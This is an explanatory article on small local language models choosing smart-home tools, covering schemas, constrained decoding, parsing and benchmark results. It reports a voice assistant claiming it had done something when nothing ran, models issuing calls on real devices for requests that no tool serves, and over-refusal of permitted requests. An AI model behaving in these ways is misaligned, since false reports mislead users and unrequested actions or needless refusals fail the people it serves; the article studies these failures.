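# Small local language models that choose among registered tools, and the deterministic code that controls what runs

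## From a spoken request to an executed tool call

Tool calling, or function calling, lets a language model operate other software. The model can only produce text, so it writes the name of a function and its arguments, and an ordinary program reads that text and runs the function. Most well-known systems use very large models in data centres, but much smaller models can do the same job on a phone, a laptop or a home server.

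"Small" has no fixed limit. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (Belcak, Heinrich and colleagues, 2025) defines a small model as one that fits on a common consumer device and answers a single user quickly enough to be practical. In 2025 that meant most models under ten billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and a limit of about eleven billion includes a few larger ones that people run the same way. *On-Device Function Calling in Google AI Edge Gallery* (Zheng, Ferev and Law, 2026) presents a model of only 270 million parameters that turns "Turn on the flashlight" into a function call on a phone with no connection. Home Assistant, an open-source platform for running a smart home, defaults to a four-billion-parameter model when its owner connects a local model server, according to its setup guide, *Ollama*. Most local models save memory through quantisation,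 which compresses each parameter to about four bits.

These models sometimes pick the wrong tool or call a tool when none fits. The frequency of these errors depends on the model and what its prompt contains, but the code around the model mostly determines how much damage they do.

### How text becomes an action

An example house has four tools. `set_light` sets the brightness of a lamp, `set_thermostat` sets a temperature, `set_lock` locks or unlocks a door, and `list_devices` returns the names of everything the system controls. No tool controls a television, though there may be an unconnected one in the living room. The residents make three requests: "dim the living room lamp", "turn off the TV" and "unlock the front door".

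A microphone picks up the request, and speech-recognition software turns it into text. *Homebot* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also does this locally, using a wake-word detector and a recogniser that transcribes as the person talks. The language model then works from the transcript, including any transcription errors.

Next, a controlling program assembles the prompt, which is the text that the model will continue. It holds some standing instructions, the transcript and the tool registry: the fixed list, written by developers, of functions the system can run. Each entry has a name, a description in plain language and a schema, meaning a machine-readable statement of the arguments that the function accepts. The entry for the lamps might look like this:

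```json
{
  "name": "set_light",
  "description": "Set the brightness of one lamp. 0 turns it off.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "device": {
        "type": "string",
        "enum": ["living_room_lamp", "hall_lamp"]
      },
      "brightness": {
        "type": "integer",
        "minimum": 0,
        "maximum": 100
      }
    },
    "required": ["device", "brightness"],
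    "additionalProperties": false
  }
}
```

The schema allows only two lamps and a whole number from 0 to 100. The description matters just as much, because the model has little else to rely on. Home Assistant's guide *Exposing scripts to LLM conversation agents* warns that a script without a good description is effectively unavailable to the model.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. Anthropic launched it so that developers would no longer have to write a custom connection for each new data source (Anthropic, *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*). The July 2026 specification (Model Context Protocol, *Tools*, 2026) defines the format of a registry entry like the one above, of the message that lists the tools, and of the message that calls one.

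The model now continues the prompt. It can write an ordinary sentence for the user, or it can write a proposed call:

```json
{
  "name": "set_light",
  "arguments": {"device": "living_room_lamp", "brightness": 40}
}
```

This call is still only text, and the program has not yet run it. "Dim" doesn't specify a brightness, so the model had to supply the 40. The program parses the text into a name and a set of arguments, looks up the name in the registry, checks the arguments against the schema and runs the function. Home Assistant, for example, validates the arguments before it passes them to the tool. The result goes back into the prompt as more text, and the model writes either a reply to the user or another call. *One day, one feature* (k33g, 2026) describes this loop in Mini Me, a program that runs tools for local models and allows ten rounds by default.

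If the model calls a tool that isn't in the registry, the program has nothing to run. This is mostly harmless, but the user may not notice the failure. In the forum thread *Local LLM*, a Home Assistant user describes a local model that answered media-player commands by calling `HassCallService`, a tool the system did not recognise. Nothing happened, but the voice assistant reported that it had done what the user asked.

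If a user says "turn off the TV" and no television is on the list of devices, the model should not propose a call. *Not Every Call Needs a Frontier Model* (Kasnesis, Chatzigeorgiou and colleagues, 2026) includes the prompt of a working home-automation system, Wactorz, which covers this case. The prompt instructs the model to return an empty list of actions and forbids it to pick a light or a switch instead. The stated reason is that acting on the wrong device is far worse than doing nothing. However, small models do not always follow instructions in a prompt.

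### Why run the model at home

*Trail* (Masood, Vasisht and Gupta, 2026) gives two reasons for controlling a smart home locally. A cloud service receives private data from the house, and it stops working when the network fails. Microsoft's *Evaluate Small Language Model Function Calling using the Azure AI Evaluation SDK* (2026) also cites cost and delay, and mentions settings with intermittent internet, such as remote research stations.

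Belcak and colleagues make the broadest case for small models. They argue that an agent uses only a narrow slice of what a large model can do, because its prompts and tools confine it to a few repetitive tasks. Code has to parse the output, so a model trained on one strict format is preferable to a versatile one that occasionally produces another. Small models can also be adapted in a few hours of GPU time, and the paper estimates that serving a model with seven billion parameters takes a tenth to a thirtieth of the time, energy and computation needed for one with 70 to 175 billion.

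Belcak and colleagues also consider the objection that larger models will do better than small ones of the same generation at any language task, however narrow, because they have better general language understanding. They reply that developers can fine-tune a small model for its task (train it further on examples) and that agents break hard problems into pieces too simple for the difference to matter. This reply fits the lamp example better than the television one, because "Turn off the TV" is already a simple request, and the difficulty is recognizing that the list doesn't include a television.

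The other objection is that a data centre keeps its machines busy by serving many customers, which may cancel the savings from a smaller model. Belcak and colleagues concede that this question is unsettled. A household running its own model pays no fee per call, but it has bought hardware that sits idle for most of the day.

Local models are not always fast, either. In *Small Models, Big Tasks* (2025), Kavathekar, Donakanti and colleagues ran five models on a development kit with a phone processor. The fastest took over a minute per request, and one took between two and six minutes depending on the setup. Some of that time was probably wasted, since the models often kept writing after the answer. More recently, Zheng and colleagues measured Google's 270-million-parameter model on a Pixel 7 Pro and found that it reads 1,916 tokens (word fragments) a second and writes 142. At those speeds,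 a thousand-token prompt and a forty-token call take under a second together, though this model is a fifth of the size of the smallest that Kavathekar and colleagues tried. *A Generative AI-Driven Architecture for Whole-Home Intelligent Services* (2026) cites an on-device home assistant that took five to six seconds on average, which is tolerable for a single command but tedious in a conversation.

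The main drawback of small models is that they are less reliable. Home Assistant warns that they are more likely to make mistakes and may not hold a conversation reliably once they have tools. It suggests setting up the same model twice, once for talking and once for controlling the house. *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025), a survey, recommends small models as the default for most agent work, but it recommends large ones for long chains of reasoning, very long documents and safety-critical judgement, which arguably includes controlling a front door.

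### Scoring a call

Name accuracy and full-call accuracy are easy to confuse. Name accuracy is the share of requests for which the model names a correct tool, whatever arguments it supplies. Full-call accuracy is the share for which the tool and all its arguments are acceptable. The gap between them can be wide. After fine-tuning, one 3.8-billion-parameter model that Kavathekar and colleagues tested picked the right functions 99% of the time but got the whole answer right only 83% of the time. In the house, a model with those scores would nearly always choose `set_light` when somebody mentions a lamp, but would set the wrong lamp or the wrong brightness about one time in six.

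The usual public test comes from *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* by Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025), who built it from functions that experts selected and users contributed. In each item, the model receives a request and one or more function descriptions. In one item, reproduced in Inspect Evals' *BFCL*, a player wants to know the probability of getting exactly five sixes in twenty rolls of a die that lands on six 60% of the time. The available function computes binomial probabilities, and the correct call sets `n` to 20, `k` to 5 and `p` to 0.6.

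That item comes from a part of BFCL that runs the function, but much of the benchmark doesn't run anything. Instead, the scorer parses the model's output into an abstract syntax tree and compares it with a stored answer. This tree is the structure a compiler recovers from source code, here with the function name at the top and the arguments as branches. According to *APIGen* (2024), the comparison covers the function name, the required arguments and their data types. *UniACE* (2026), which restates the rules of the benchmark's fourth version, adds that the name's capitalization must match, that a call fails if it includes an invented argument, and that the number of calls must be correct. NVIDIA's *BFCL Evaluations* shows that the acceptable answers are stored in separate files, one for each test category.

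In the lamp example, a call to `set_light` with `living_room_lamp` and any brightness that the answer file accepts for "dim" would pass. A call to `Set_Light` would fail, as would one that added a fade time, even if a resident would have been happy with the lamp.

This scoring method extends easily to thousands of functions because nobody has to build a working version of each. However, *Switchcraft* (2026) documents correct calls that the checker marked wrong, including one kind of nested argument that crashed the check and failed the entire item regardless of the model's output. A "BFCL score" reported without a version or category can mean several things, because the benchmark has grown. The developers' package page, *Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, lists four versions, which cover single calls, then user-contributed data, then multi-turn tasks, then web search and memory.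 The single-call categories are the closest match for the house.

### Four ways for a call to be wrong

A proposed call can be too malformed for the program to parse, name the wrong tool, or name the right tool with the wrong arguments. It can also be a call that the model should not have made at all. Masood and colleagues gave seven requests to three Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, in an imaginary home with two lights, a thermostat and a front-door lock. The models are old now, but between them they made all four kinds of error.

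| Error | In the example house | In the test by Masood and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Malformed call | A missing bracket in the JSON | The 3B model wrote a colon where the command needed a full stop |
| Wrong tool | `set_thermostat` for "dim the living room lamp" | Asked to secure the front door, the 7B model called unlock and then lock |
| Wrong arguments | `hall_lamp` for the living room lamp | Asked for "a bit warmer" at 21°C, the 1.5B model chose 24°C, where the answer key had 22°C |
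| Call that should not exist | `set_light` with brightness 0 for "turn off the TV" | Asked to "turn off the light" in a home with two, all three models turned off the one in the living room |

The distinction between a correct call and an error is not always clear. When a user asked for the balcony light to be set to 150%, the 7B model set it to 100%. Masood and colleagues count this as an error because the request was impossible, though many users would consider it sensible.

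Benchmarks categorize errors differently. Microsoft's example code scores each output separately on whether the JSON is valid, whether the function names exist, and whether the call exactly matches the expected one. A call to the wrong function can still pass the function-name check. For example, calling `set_light` in response to "turn off the TV" passes because `set_light` exists. *PluginEval* (2026) includes requests for which calling a particular tool is a mistake, and counts those calls separately from missed tools and bad arguments.

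BFCL tests for unwanted calls in a separate category, but papers name it differently. In the *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025), "irrelevance detection" means making no call when no function fits, and "relevance detection" means making some suitable call when one does. *The Breeze 2 Herd of Models* (2025) uses "relevance detection" for making no call. A high "relevance detection" score can therefore mean that a model avoids unwanted calls or only that it makes a call when a function fits, depending on the paper.

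### The model proposes and code decides

Ordinary code can catch some of these errors with certainty. A parser rejects the missing bracket. A lookup in the registry rejects an invented tool, such as the bedroom air conditioner that the 7B model tried to switch on in a home without one. The schema rejects a brightness of 150. But a call to `set_light` with the living room lamp and a brightness of 0 passes all these checks, and the error can be found only by comparing the call with the request. Masood and colleagues similarly hold that the running system should enforce syntax and limits, while the model has to work out what the user meant or abstain.

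Belcak and colleagues describe two arrangements. In one, the language model directs the sequence of tool calls. In the other, which they call code agency, a dedicated controller program directs everything and the model at most handles the conversation. The example house uses an arrangement between these two, in which the model picks a tool and fills in the arguments, and code determines whether the call runs. Parts of this arrangement already exist elsewhere. k33g describes a setting that makes Mini Me submit every shell command to the user before running it, and the Model Context Protocol specification recommends confirmation before sensitive operations.

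The code's final say over what runs matters even when the model proposes the right call. For the request "Unlock the front door", that call is `set_lock` with the front door and the state "unlocked", and a benchmark would score it as fully correct. But whether the door should open depends on who spoke, and someone on the porch can produce the same transcript as someone in the kitchen. Code can check information that the transcript leaves out, such as which phone sent the request, what time it is and whether a resident has pressed "confirm". A gate is deterministic code that allows, denies or escalates each call before it runs. It could allow every lamp call, refuse to unlock anything after midnight and send other unlock calls to a resident for approval. The midnight rule holds regardless of how accurate the model is.

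## Getting a well-formed call out of the model

The program in the example house can parse a proposed call only if the model writes it in JSON, the bracketed format shown earlier, with no other text around it. Small models often propose the right call but format it incorrectly.

### Why small models break the format

Many format errors start with the prompt. A chat model learns from transcripts in one fixed layout, with special markers around each turn, a set place for the tool list and usually a pair of tags around each call. The chat template is the code that puts a new request into this layout. If the controlling program skips it, the prompt no longer resembles the training data. Janghoon Lee (2026), in *Repair, Not Improvement*, gave three Qwen3 models the same tool-selection prompts with and without the template. Using the template reduced the share of English replies with no readable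 answer from 48.5% to 1.8% for the 0.6-billion-parameter model, and from 9.2% to 0.5% for the four-billion-parameter model.

A faulty template can cause less obvious errors. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, describes a template bug that sometimes led the model to write `date_of_birth` where the tool required `dob`. Fixing it raised single-turn accuracy on BFCL from 74.65% to 76.98%.

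Other errors come from patterns in the training data. Code on the web usually sits between Markdown fences (lines of three backticks), so models that write JSON tend to add the fences too. In the mobile app that *Less Is More* (2026) describes, most early replies had them, and 20 to 30% still did after the developers forbade them in the prompt. The model also translated JSON keys into the user's language, so a program looking for `word` found `palabra`. *Enhancing Tool Learning in Large Language Models with Hierarchical Error Checklists* (2025) lists calls that put the tool's name under `Name` instead of `name`, and calls that begin with a sentence announcing them.

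*Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (2025) found that small models write plausible tool names that aren't in the registry, because they learned other naming conventions in training. The paper's method renames the tools. It generates several candidate names for each tool and keeps the one most familiar to the model, which cuts these errors by 80%.

The five models that Kavathekar and colleagues tested often kept generating text after the answer, sometimes moving on to an unrelated question. When the prompt asked for JSON without giving examples, only DeepSeek-Coder, which has 1.3 billion parameters, produced any output that parsed, and it did so about 7% of the time. Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised that to 89%. Fine-tuning brought DeepSeek-Coder and Phi-3-mini above 99% but left the other three models at zero.

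The opposite failure is that the model never starts the call. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ASA*, trained a simple classifier on the internal activations of Qwen2.5-1.5B, and it predicted almost perfectly whether a request needed a tool. The model still produced no valid call for over 80% of the requests that needed one.

### A benchmark with the choice taken out

*Beyond Fluent Generation* (Shahriar and Mastoi, 2026) came close to measuring the format problem by itself. Each of its 100 prompts names the tool, gives every argument value and asks for a JSON object with the keys `tool` and `parameters`, so the model only has to copy the name and values into the object. The prompts cover five mock tools, with 20 prompts each for weather, web search, calculation, email and to-do items. A typical prompt asks for the calculation tool with the expression 12+18/3.

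Five models answered every prompt twice, once with greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token, and once with sampling, which draws a token at random but favours the probable ones. A lenient parser then removed any code fences, took everything from the first opening brace to the last closing brace, and tried to read it as JSON. A reply succeeded if the recovered object had the right tool and all the expected arguments, with matching values.

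| Model | Greedy | Sampled |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 75% | 79% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 72% | 32% |
| TinyLlama-1.1B-Chat | 0% | 7% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0% | 3% |
| Phi-1.5 | 0% | 0% |

With 100 prompts, the gap between 75% and 79% is small enough to be noise. The smaller Qwen model's drop is too large for that, since 50 prompts succeeded only with greedy decoding and 10 only with sampling. Randomness probably hurt the weaker model more because one badly sampled token can ruin a JSON object.

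Most failures occurred before there was a tool name to check. Shahriar and Mastoi report 658 failures, 588 of them at JSON recovery, but their stage-by-stage results add up to 732 failures, 688 of them at that stage. Either way, roughly nine in ten failures occurred there. The unreadable replies included Python code, repeated objects and truncated text. Only three failures came from a wrong value. With greedy decoding, all 75 objects the parser recovered from Qwen2.5-1.5B were completely correct, but the model failed all 20 weather prompts because of formatting errors. With sampling, it got 14 of the 20 right.

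Almost none of the 1,000 raw replies would have worked without the lenient parser. Only five were valid JSON as they stood, all from Qwen2.5-1.5B with sampling.

These figures are a poor guide to how a current home assistant would perform. The models date from 2023 and 2024, only TinyLlama is explicitly tuned for chat, and the benchmark used no chat templates, which Lee's comparison suggests matter a great deal. A limit of 150 tokens may have cut some replies short. Compression didn't cause the errors, because the models ran unquantised, at 32 bits per weight. Running them that way also made them slow, and on an unspecified processor the larger Qwen model averaged 31 seconds to write up to 50 tokens. In one respect the benchmark was easier than real use, because its prompts named the tool and spelled out every value, which real users don't do.

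### Constrained decoding, one token at a time

Constrained decoding prevents malformed output by blocking, at each step of generation, every token that would break a given grammar.

1. **Compile.** A library such as XGrammar turns the schema into a grammar, and the grammar into a state machine that records which tokens may come next at each point. After `{"name": "`, for instance, only the beginnings of registered tool names may follow.
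2. **Mask.** The model scores every token in its vocabulary as usual. The decoder then sets the score of each disallowed token to minus infinity, which makes its probability zero.
3. **Renormalise.** The remaining probabilities no longer add up to 1, so the decoder divides each of them by their sum, Z. An allowed token with probability P now has probability P/Z.
4. **Sample.** The decoder picks a token, the state machine moves to its next state, and the cycle repeats.

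Suppose a resident of the example house says "turn off the TV", and the model has already written `{"name": "`. The prompt includes an instruction to answer `no_call` if no tool fits. The example below uses invented probabilities, treats each name as a single token, and omits `list_devices` to keep the calculation short.

| Next token | Model alone | Grammar with three tools | Same grammar plus `no_call` |
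|---|---|---|---|
| `turn_off_tv` | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| `no_call` | 0.30 | 0 | 0.60 |
| `set_light` | 0.14 | 0.70 | 0.28 |
| `set_thermostat` | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| `set_lock` | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.04 |

Without the grammar, the model would most likely write `turn_off_tv`. The registry has no such tool, so nothing would happen. With the three-tool grammar, Z is 0.14 + 0.04 + 0.02 = 0.20, and the probability of `set_light` rises from 0.14 to 0.70. The model writes a valid call that turns off a lamp. The constraint has turned a harmless error into a substitution error, which is a call to a real tool that the user didn't ask for. Neither a grammar nor a schema check can catch this kind of error.

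Real tool names usually span several tokens. As Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) point out in *The Format Tax*, the mask checks only whether the next token is legal, not whether it leads to a sensible call. If the model starts to write `light_off`, which doesn't exist, and the tokeniser splits the name after `li`, the mask allows `li` because `list_devices` also starts with it. The only legal continuation is then `st_devices`, so the system lists the devices instead of turning off the light.

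### The grammar needs a way to say no

Adding the entry `no_call` to the grammar raises Z to 0.50 and makes declining the most probable answer, as the last column of the table shows. Without it, the model cannot decline, regardless of the prompt. A developer can add the option to decline as one more name, or write a grammar that accepts either a call or an ordinary sentence.

Adding the option doesn't guarantee that the model will use it as often as before. In the main experiment of *Repair, Not Improvement*, Janghoon Lee gave Qwen3 models 200 requests that one of ten listed tools could serve, and the same 200 requests with that tool missing from the list. The grammar allowed the ten names and "None". These are the results in English, with free generation first and constrained decoding second:

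| Model | Correctly declined | Correct tool chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 65.0% → 35.5% | 26.0% → 43.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 77.0% → 50.5% | 33.8% → 45.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 57.0% → 48.2% | 12.9% → 72.5% |

The constraint made every model better at picking a tool and worse at declining. In Korean, all three models also got better at picking a tool, but only the 1.7-billion-parameter model clearly got worse at declining.

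A third condition separated two effects of a grammar by limiting the model to one line but leaving its choice of words free. Compared with that baseline, the grammar did recover 698 refusals across the experiment. In 545 of them, the unconstrained reply had contained no readable answer. Lee concludes that the grammar repairs output but does not change the model's judgment. These runs used raw prompts without the chat template, which produced more unreadable output than a normal deployment would, so the size of both effects may differ there.

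A grammar can also block every call by accident. Li, Zhang and Lv (2026), in *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs*, tested six open models that called a tool in every trial. When the researchers also required the final reply to follow a JSON schema, the models made no calls, even with a setting meant to make a tool call compulsory. Qwen models open each call with a tag that starts with an angle bracket. A JSON object can't start with one, so the mask that enforces the schema blocked the tag. The models had 20 to 397 billion parameters, but a small Qwen model with the same tags would also be blocked, because the mask acts after the model has produced its scores. Fine-tuning didn't help, for the same reason. Running the model twice did help, first with tools and no schema, then with the schema and no tools.

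### Whether the constraint worsens the choice

A separate dispute is whether masking makes a model choose worse among the answers the grammar allows. *Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) proves that under certain conditions it cannot. If the grammar allows the correct answer, the constrained decoder writes it with the unconstrained model's probability divided by the value of Z at each step. No Z is larger than 1, so masking can't lower that probability. In the example, `no_call` went from 0.30 to 0.60. If the grammar excludes the correct answer, its probability falls to zero.

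Their experimental results were consistent with the proof. On arithmetic and letter puzzles, with the same prompt and expected format, constrained decoding matched or beat free generation. The largest gains, up to 17.4%, came from rules about the answer's content, such as requiring exactly four letters.

In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) asked Qwen2.5-1.5B to schedule 200 meetings through a calendar tool. Every call was valid, whether JSON was requested only in the prompt or the decoder enforced the schema, but enforcing the schema reduced the share of correct calls from 91.5% to 48%. Nearly all the new errors were wrong durations. In one, the user wanted 30 minutes with Leo and the model booked 180, which a real calendar would have accepted.

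This doesn't necessarily contradict the proof, which compares the probability of one exact piece of text with and without the mask. If the decoding software also fixes the key order or spacing, it may exclude the text the model would normally write and force the same content into a less familiar arrangement. Ray's other results suggest that the software matters. SmolLM2 scored differently on two serving engines and was the only model in the main test that gained accuracy from the constraint. On average across the three models in that test, enforcing a schema raised valid output from 61.5% to 100% but cut correct answers from 19.7% to 11.0%.

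Larger comparisons differ on whether asking for a format or enforcing it lowers accuracy more. *The Format Tax* covered six open models on mathematics, science and logic. Asking for a format in the prompt lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and enforcing it lowered accuracy by 1.6. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) found nearly the reverse on school mathematics. Asking for JSON barely lowered accuracy, while enforcing it lowered accuracy by 1.2 points on Qwen3-8B and 25.3 on Llama-3.1-8B. Both studies measured reasoning, so the losses may not carry over to simple commands such as "dim the living room lamp", which need very little of it.

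Results on actual function calls are scarcer. *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (2026) tested models that fill in a text in parallel instead of writing it from left to right. On part of BFCL, switching one seven-billion-parameter model from greedy decoding to sampling cut its accuracy from 63.9% to 22.3%, and the constraint recovered most of the loss. Together with Lee's tool-choice figures, this suggests that a constraint helps most when the unconstrained output is bad. Ray's calendar model already wrote valid JSON every time, so there was no invalid JSON for the schema to prevent.

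For requests that need reasoning, Ray recommends letting the model reason in free text and constraining only the final object. In a small test on four models, this gave 40.7% correct answers, against 26.8% when the schema applied from the first token. The extra text takes time, and the mask may too. *When Correct Isn't Usable* (2026) measured delays 3.6 to 8.2 times those of plain generation, but Ray's calendar calls took 1.69 seconds with the schema and 1.63 without.

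### Constraint or lenient parsing

The alternative is to let the model write freely and clean up its output afterwards, as Shahriar and Mastoi's parser did. This works with any model, adds almost no delay and doesn't change the model's choice. For Qwen2.5-1.5B with sampling, only 5% of replies were readable without the parser, while 79% of calls were correct with it.

A parser that tolerates extra text around a call can misread the reply. If a reply contains two objects, a parser that cuts from the first brace to the last takes both and any text between them, and usually fails. A reply that quotes a call to reject it is worse. For example, someone on the porch asks for the door to open, and the model explains that it shouldn't run `set_lock` with the state "unlocked", but writes out the full call. The parser discards the explanation and keeps the call. Removing code fences is fairly safe,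 but when there is other prose around a call, it is safer to reject the reply or ask the model again. Shahriar and Mastoi likewise recommend rejecting ambiguous output and defaulting to no action.

Lenient parsing hides how badly the model follows the format. A developer who sees 79% has no reason to suspect that a stricter parser, perhaps introduced by a routine library update, would lower the figure to 5% or less. Logging the raw replies and counting how many parse without changes would reveal the problem.

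Constrained decoding hides signs that the model is choosing the wrong tools. Every reply parses, so the parse rate stays at 100% whether the calls are right or wrong, as it did in both versions of Ray's calendar test. It also prevents the model from inventing tool names, which removes useful evidence of what users want. A developer who sees many calls to `turn_off_tv` in a log can infer that people want to control a television.

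The decoder can recover some of that information by recording Z, which it computes anyway. In the television example, the three-tool mask removed 80% of the model's probability, which strongly suggests that the model would not have written any of the three names. In an exploratory analysis, Lee found that the amount of probability removed at the first token strongly predicted whether the constraint would do harm when it was above about half, but did not predict harm below that point. A program could ask the user what they meant when Z is low, but it would still miss mistakes where the model puts nearly all its probability on the wrong registered tool. To count those, a developer needs test requests with known answers, including some that no tool can serve.

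## Choosing the right tool, or none

Kasnesis and colleagues wrote 280 test requests with known answers to count wrong choices in Wactorz, the home-automation system whose prompt tells the model not to pick a light when the house has no television. Some of the requests can't be served by any tool. The study, published in October 2026, uses the device lists of two real Home Assistant installations, a household and an office. Some requests are possible in only one of the buildings because the other lacks the device.

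### Nine models and five jobs

Wactorz uses a language model for five jobs. The model sorts each request by intent: immediate device control, Home Assistant management, a standing rule, or anything else. It labels each management request with one of ten actions, such as creating an automation. For device control, it turns a command into a list of calls, each naming a device in the building. It also plans standing rules and writes Python code for them.

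The scoring is strict. Intents and action labels have to match the answer key exactly. In device control the whole set of actions has to match, so a reply that dims the right lamp and also starts a fan counts as wrong. If the building doesn't have the device, the only correct answer is an empty list. These are the accuracies in percent, with the number of cases in brackets:

| Model | Intent (36) | Action label (28) | Device control (116) | Planning (50) | Code (50) |
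|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 50.0 | 71.4 | 33.6 | 8.0 | 24.0 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 61.1 | 78.6 | 62.1 | 30.0 | 36.0 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 91.7 | 92.9 | 50.9 | 52.0 | 38.0 |
| Gemma4 E2B | 83.3 | 89.3 | 56.0 | 46.0 | 34.0 |
| Gemma4 E4B | 91.7 | 96.4 | 81.9 | 50.0 | 80.0 |
| Gemma4 12B | 86.1 | 89.3 | 95.7 | 76.0 | 84.0 |
| Gemma4 26B | 91.7 | 96.4 | 94.8 | 88.0 | 80.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (hosted) | 80.6 | 92.9 | 93.1 | 82.0 | 94.0 |
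| Claude Sonnet 5 (hosted) | 94.4 | 92.9 | 99.1 | 84.0 | 100.0 |

The seven Qwen and Gemma models ran locally at about four bits per weight. Each model answered each case once, with greedy decoding.

Model size predicts these scores poorly. Qwen3.5 4B scored 11 points lower than Qwen3.5 2B at device control, although it scored 30 points higher at recognising intent. Gemma4 12B beat Gemma4 26B at both device control and code. Haiku 4.5, which runs on Anthropic's servers, did worse on intent than five of the seven local models. The gap between the two local families may partly come from compression, since Google trained the Gemma models to tolerate four-bit weights, while the Qwen models were compressed only after training.

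Kasnesis and colleagues compared Gemma4 26B, the best local model overall, with each hosted model using McNemar's test, which uses only the cases where one model was right and the other wrong. Code was the only job with a significant difference (p = 0.002 against Sonnet 5 and p = 0.039 against Haiku 4.5). On device control, Sonnet 5 was right in five cases where Gemma4 26B was wrong, and the reverse never happened. This gives p = 0.062, the lowest value the test can produce with five disagreements. The result is therefore not evidence that the two models control devices equally well, and the researchers attribute the lack of significance to too few cases.

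The local models with the best scores also need a fairly powerful computer. At four bits each, the weights of Gemma4 26B alone take up about 13 GB. Even on the test machine, which had 128 GB of memory, a device-control call took 10.1 seconds with Gemma4 26B and 14.0 seconds with Gemma4 12B. The 26B model is faster because it uses only about four billion of its parameters for each token. Among models with fewer than 12 billion parameters, Gemma4 E4B had the best device-control score, 81.9%, and took 7.4 seconds per call.

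Device control accounted for 81% of the hosted models' cost because its prompt contains the building's whole device list. Running everything on Sonnet 5 cost $12.13 for the 280 cases and scored 95.4%. Using Sonnet 5 only for planning and code, and the best local model for each of the other jobs, cost $2.15 and scored 93.9%. Using the best local model for every job scored 91.8%.

### Acting and refusing

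A single accuracy figure for device control combines two different abilities, choosing the right tool for a possible request and calling none for an impossible one. Of the 116 requests, 77 were possible and 39 impossible. Over-actuation means issuing a call when the request should produce none, and over-refusal means issuing no call when a registered tool could serve the request. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages and sub-group scores, which give only a small range for two of the models.

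| Model | Correct on 77 possible requests | Acted on 39 impossible requests |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 59 | 26 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 20 | 0 |
| Gemma4 E2B | 60 | 34 |
| Gemma4 E4B | 62 to 66 | 6 to 10 |
| Gemma4 12B | 73 or 74 | 1 or 2 |

Qwen3.5 0.8B returned the same empty list for all 116 requests. Because it never turned anything on, its over-actuation rate was perfect, and its accuracy was still 33.6%. It gave 50 different answers to the 50 coding tasks, so the repetition was specific to device control. The cause could be the length of the device list or the need to copy an exact device name, but the study can't show which.

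Qwen3.5 4B returned an empty list for 56 of the 77 possible requests. It was right on 20 of the 21 it did act on, and it correctly refused all 39 impossible ones. Qwen3.5 2B handled most possible requests but also acted on two thirds of the impossible ones. Their total scores differ by only 13 cases, which could be chance given how often the two models disagreed, but the difference in how they fail is far too large to be chance.

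Gemma4 E2B acted on 34 of the 39 impossible requests (87.2%), even though the prompt includes the television case as a worked example. The 34 included all twelve "near misses", which use a plausible name for a device that isn't there. The same prompt may have made Qwen3.5 4B too cautious, since it also requires an empty list whenever a request is ambiguous, but Kasnesis and colleagues didn't test other wordings.

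Refusal rates can also vary between buildings. In the cross-building comparison, each installation had twelve impossible requests, not counting those for devices that only the other building had. Qwen3.5 2B refused none of the twelve at one installation and nine at the other. An over-actuation rate measured in one building may therefore be a poor predictor of the rate in another.

*A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools* (Ke, Yin and colleagues, 2026) found the same uneven pattern in six models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. When the prompt offered no tools, Qwen3-4B still wrote a call 53% of the time, compared with 11% for Qwen3-1.7B and 42% for Qwen3-14B. A registry lookup would stop all of those calls. When the prompt offered one unsuitable tool, the Qwen models used it at most 8% of the time, but Llama-3.1-8B used it 23% of the time. Gemma-3-4B rarely made either mistake, but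 it made a correct call on only 8% of the prompts that needed one.

Large models also call tools unnecessarily. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) reports that leading models called a tool about 20% of the time when every available tool was irrelevant, and that the error rate among open models reached 37.5%. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which a training checkpoint of a 2.5-billion-parameter Tamil model called a tool for 176 of 209 opening messages that needed none, including one where it searched Wikipedia for "hi".

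### Real devices, wrong requests

Across the nine models, Kasnesis and colleagues counted 70 calls in response to impossible requests. Of these, 53 were substitution errors, in which the model named a device that was in the building. At least 60 of the 70 calls came from Qwen3.5 2B and Gemma4 E2B, so the proportion mostly describes those two models.

A grammar that allows only valid device names would have let all 53 substitutions through. The other 17 calls named devices that don't exist. The grammar would have turned those into substitutions too, unless it also allowed an empty list.

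How much a substitution matters depends on what the house contains. If a resident of the example house says "unlock the garage" and the only lock in the registry is on the front door, a substitution unlocks the front door.

### Unwanted actions per hundred requests

The rate of unwanted actions in a real home depends on how often people ask for things the system can't do. Let q be the share of requests that are impossible. Then:

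unwanted actions per 100 requests = 100 × [q × over-actuation rate + (1 − q) × wrong-action rate]

The wrong-action rate is the share of possible requests that lead to an action the user didn't ask for. A possible request that the model ignores is a failure, but it doesn't count as a wrong action.

If 5% of requests are impossible (q = 5%), the first term for Gemma4 E2B is 100 × 0.05 × 0.872, or about 4.4 unwanted actions per 100 requests. In a house that gets 20 commands a day, that is about six unwanted actions a week from impossible requests alone. At q = 20%, the term rises to 17.4. In the benchmark, q was 34%, which is probably much higher than in most homes, but Kasnesis and colleagues didn't measure how often residents ask for missing devices.

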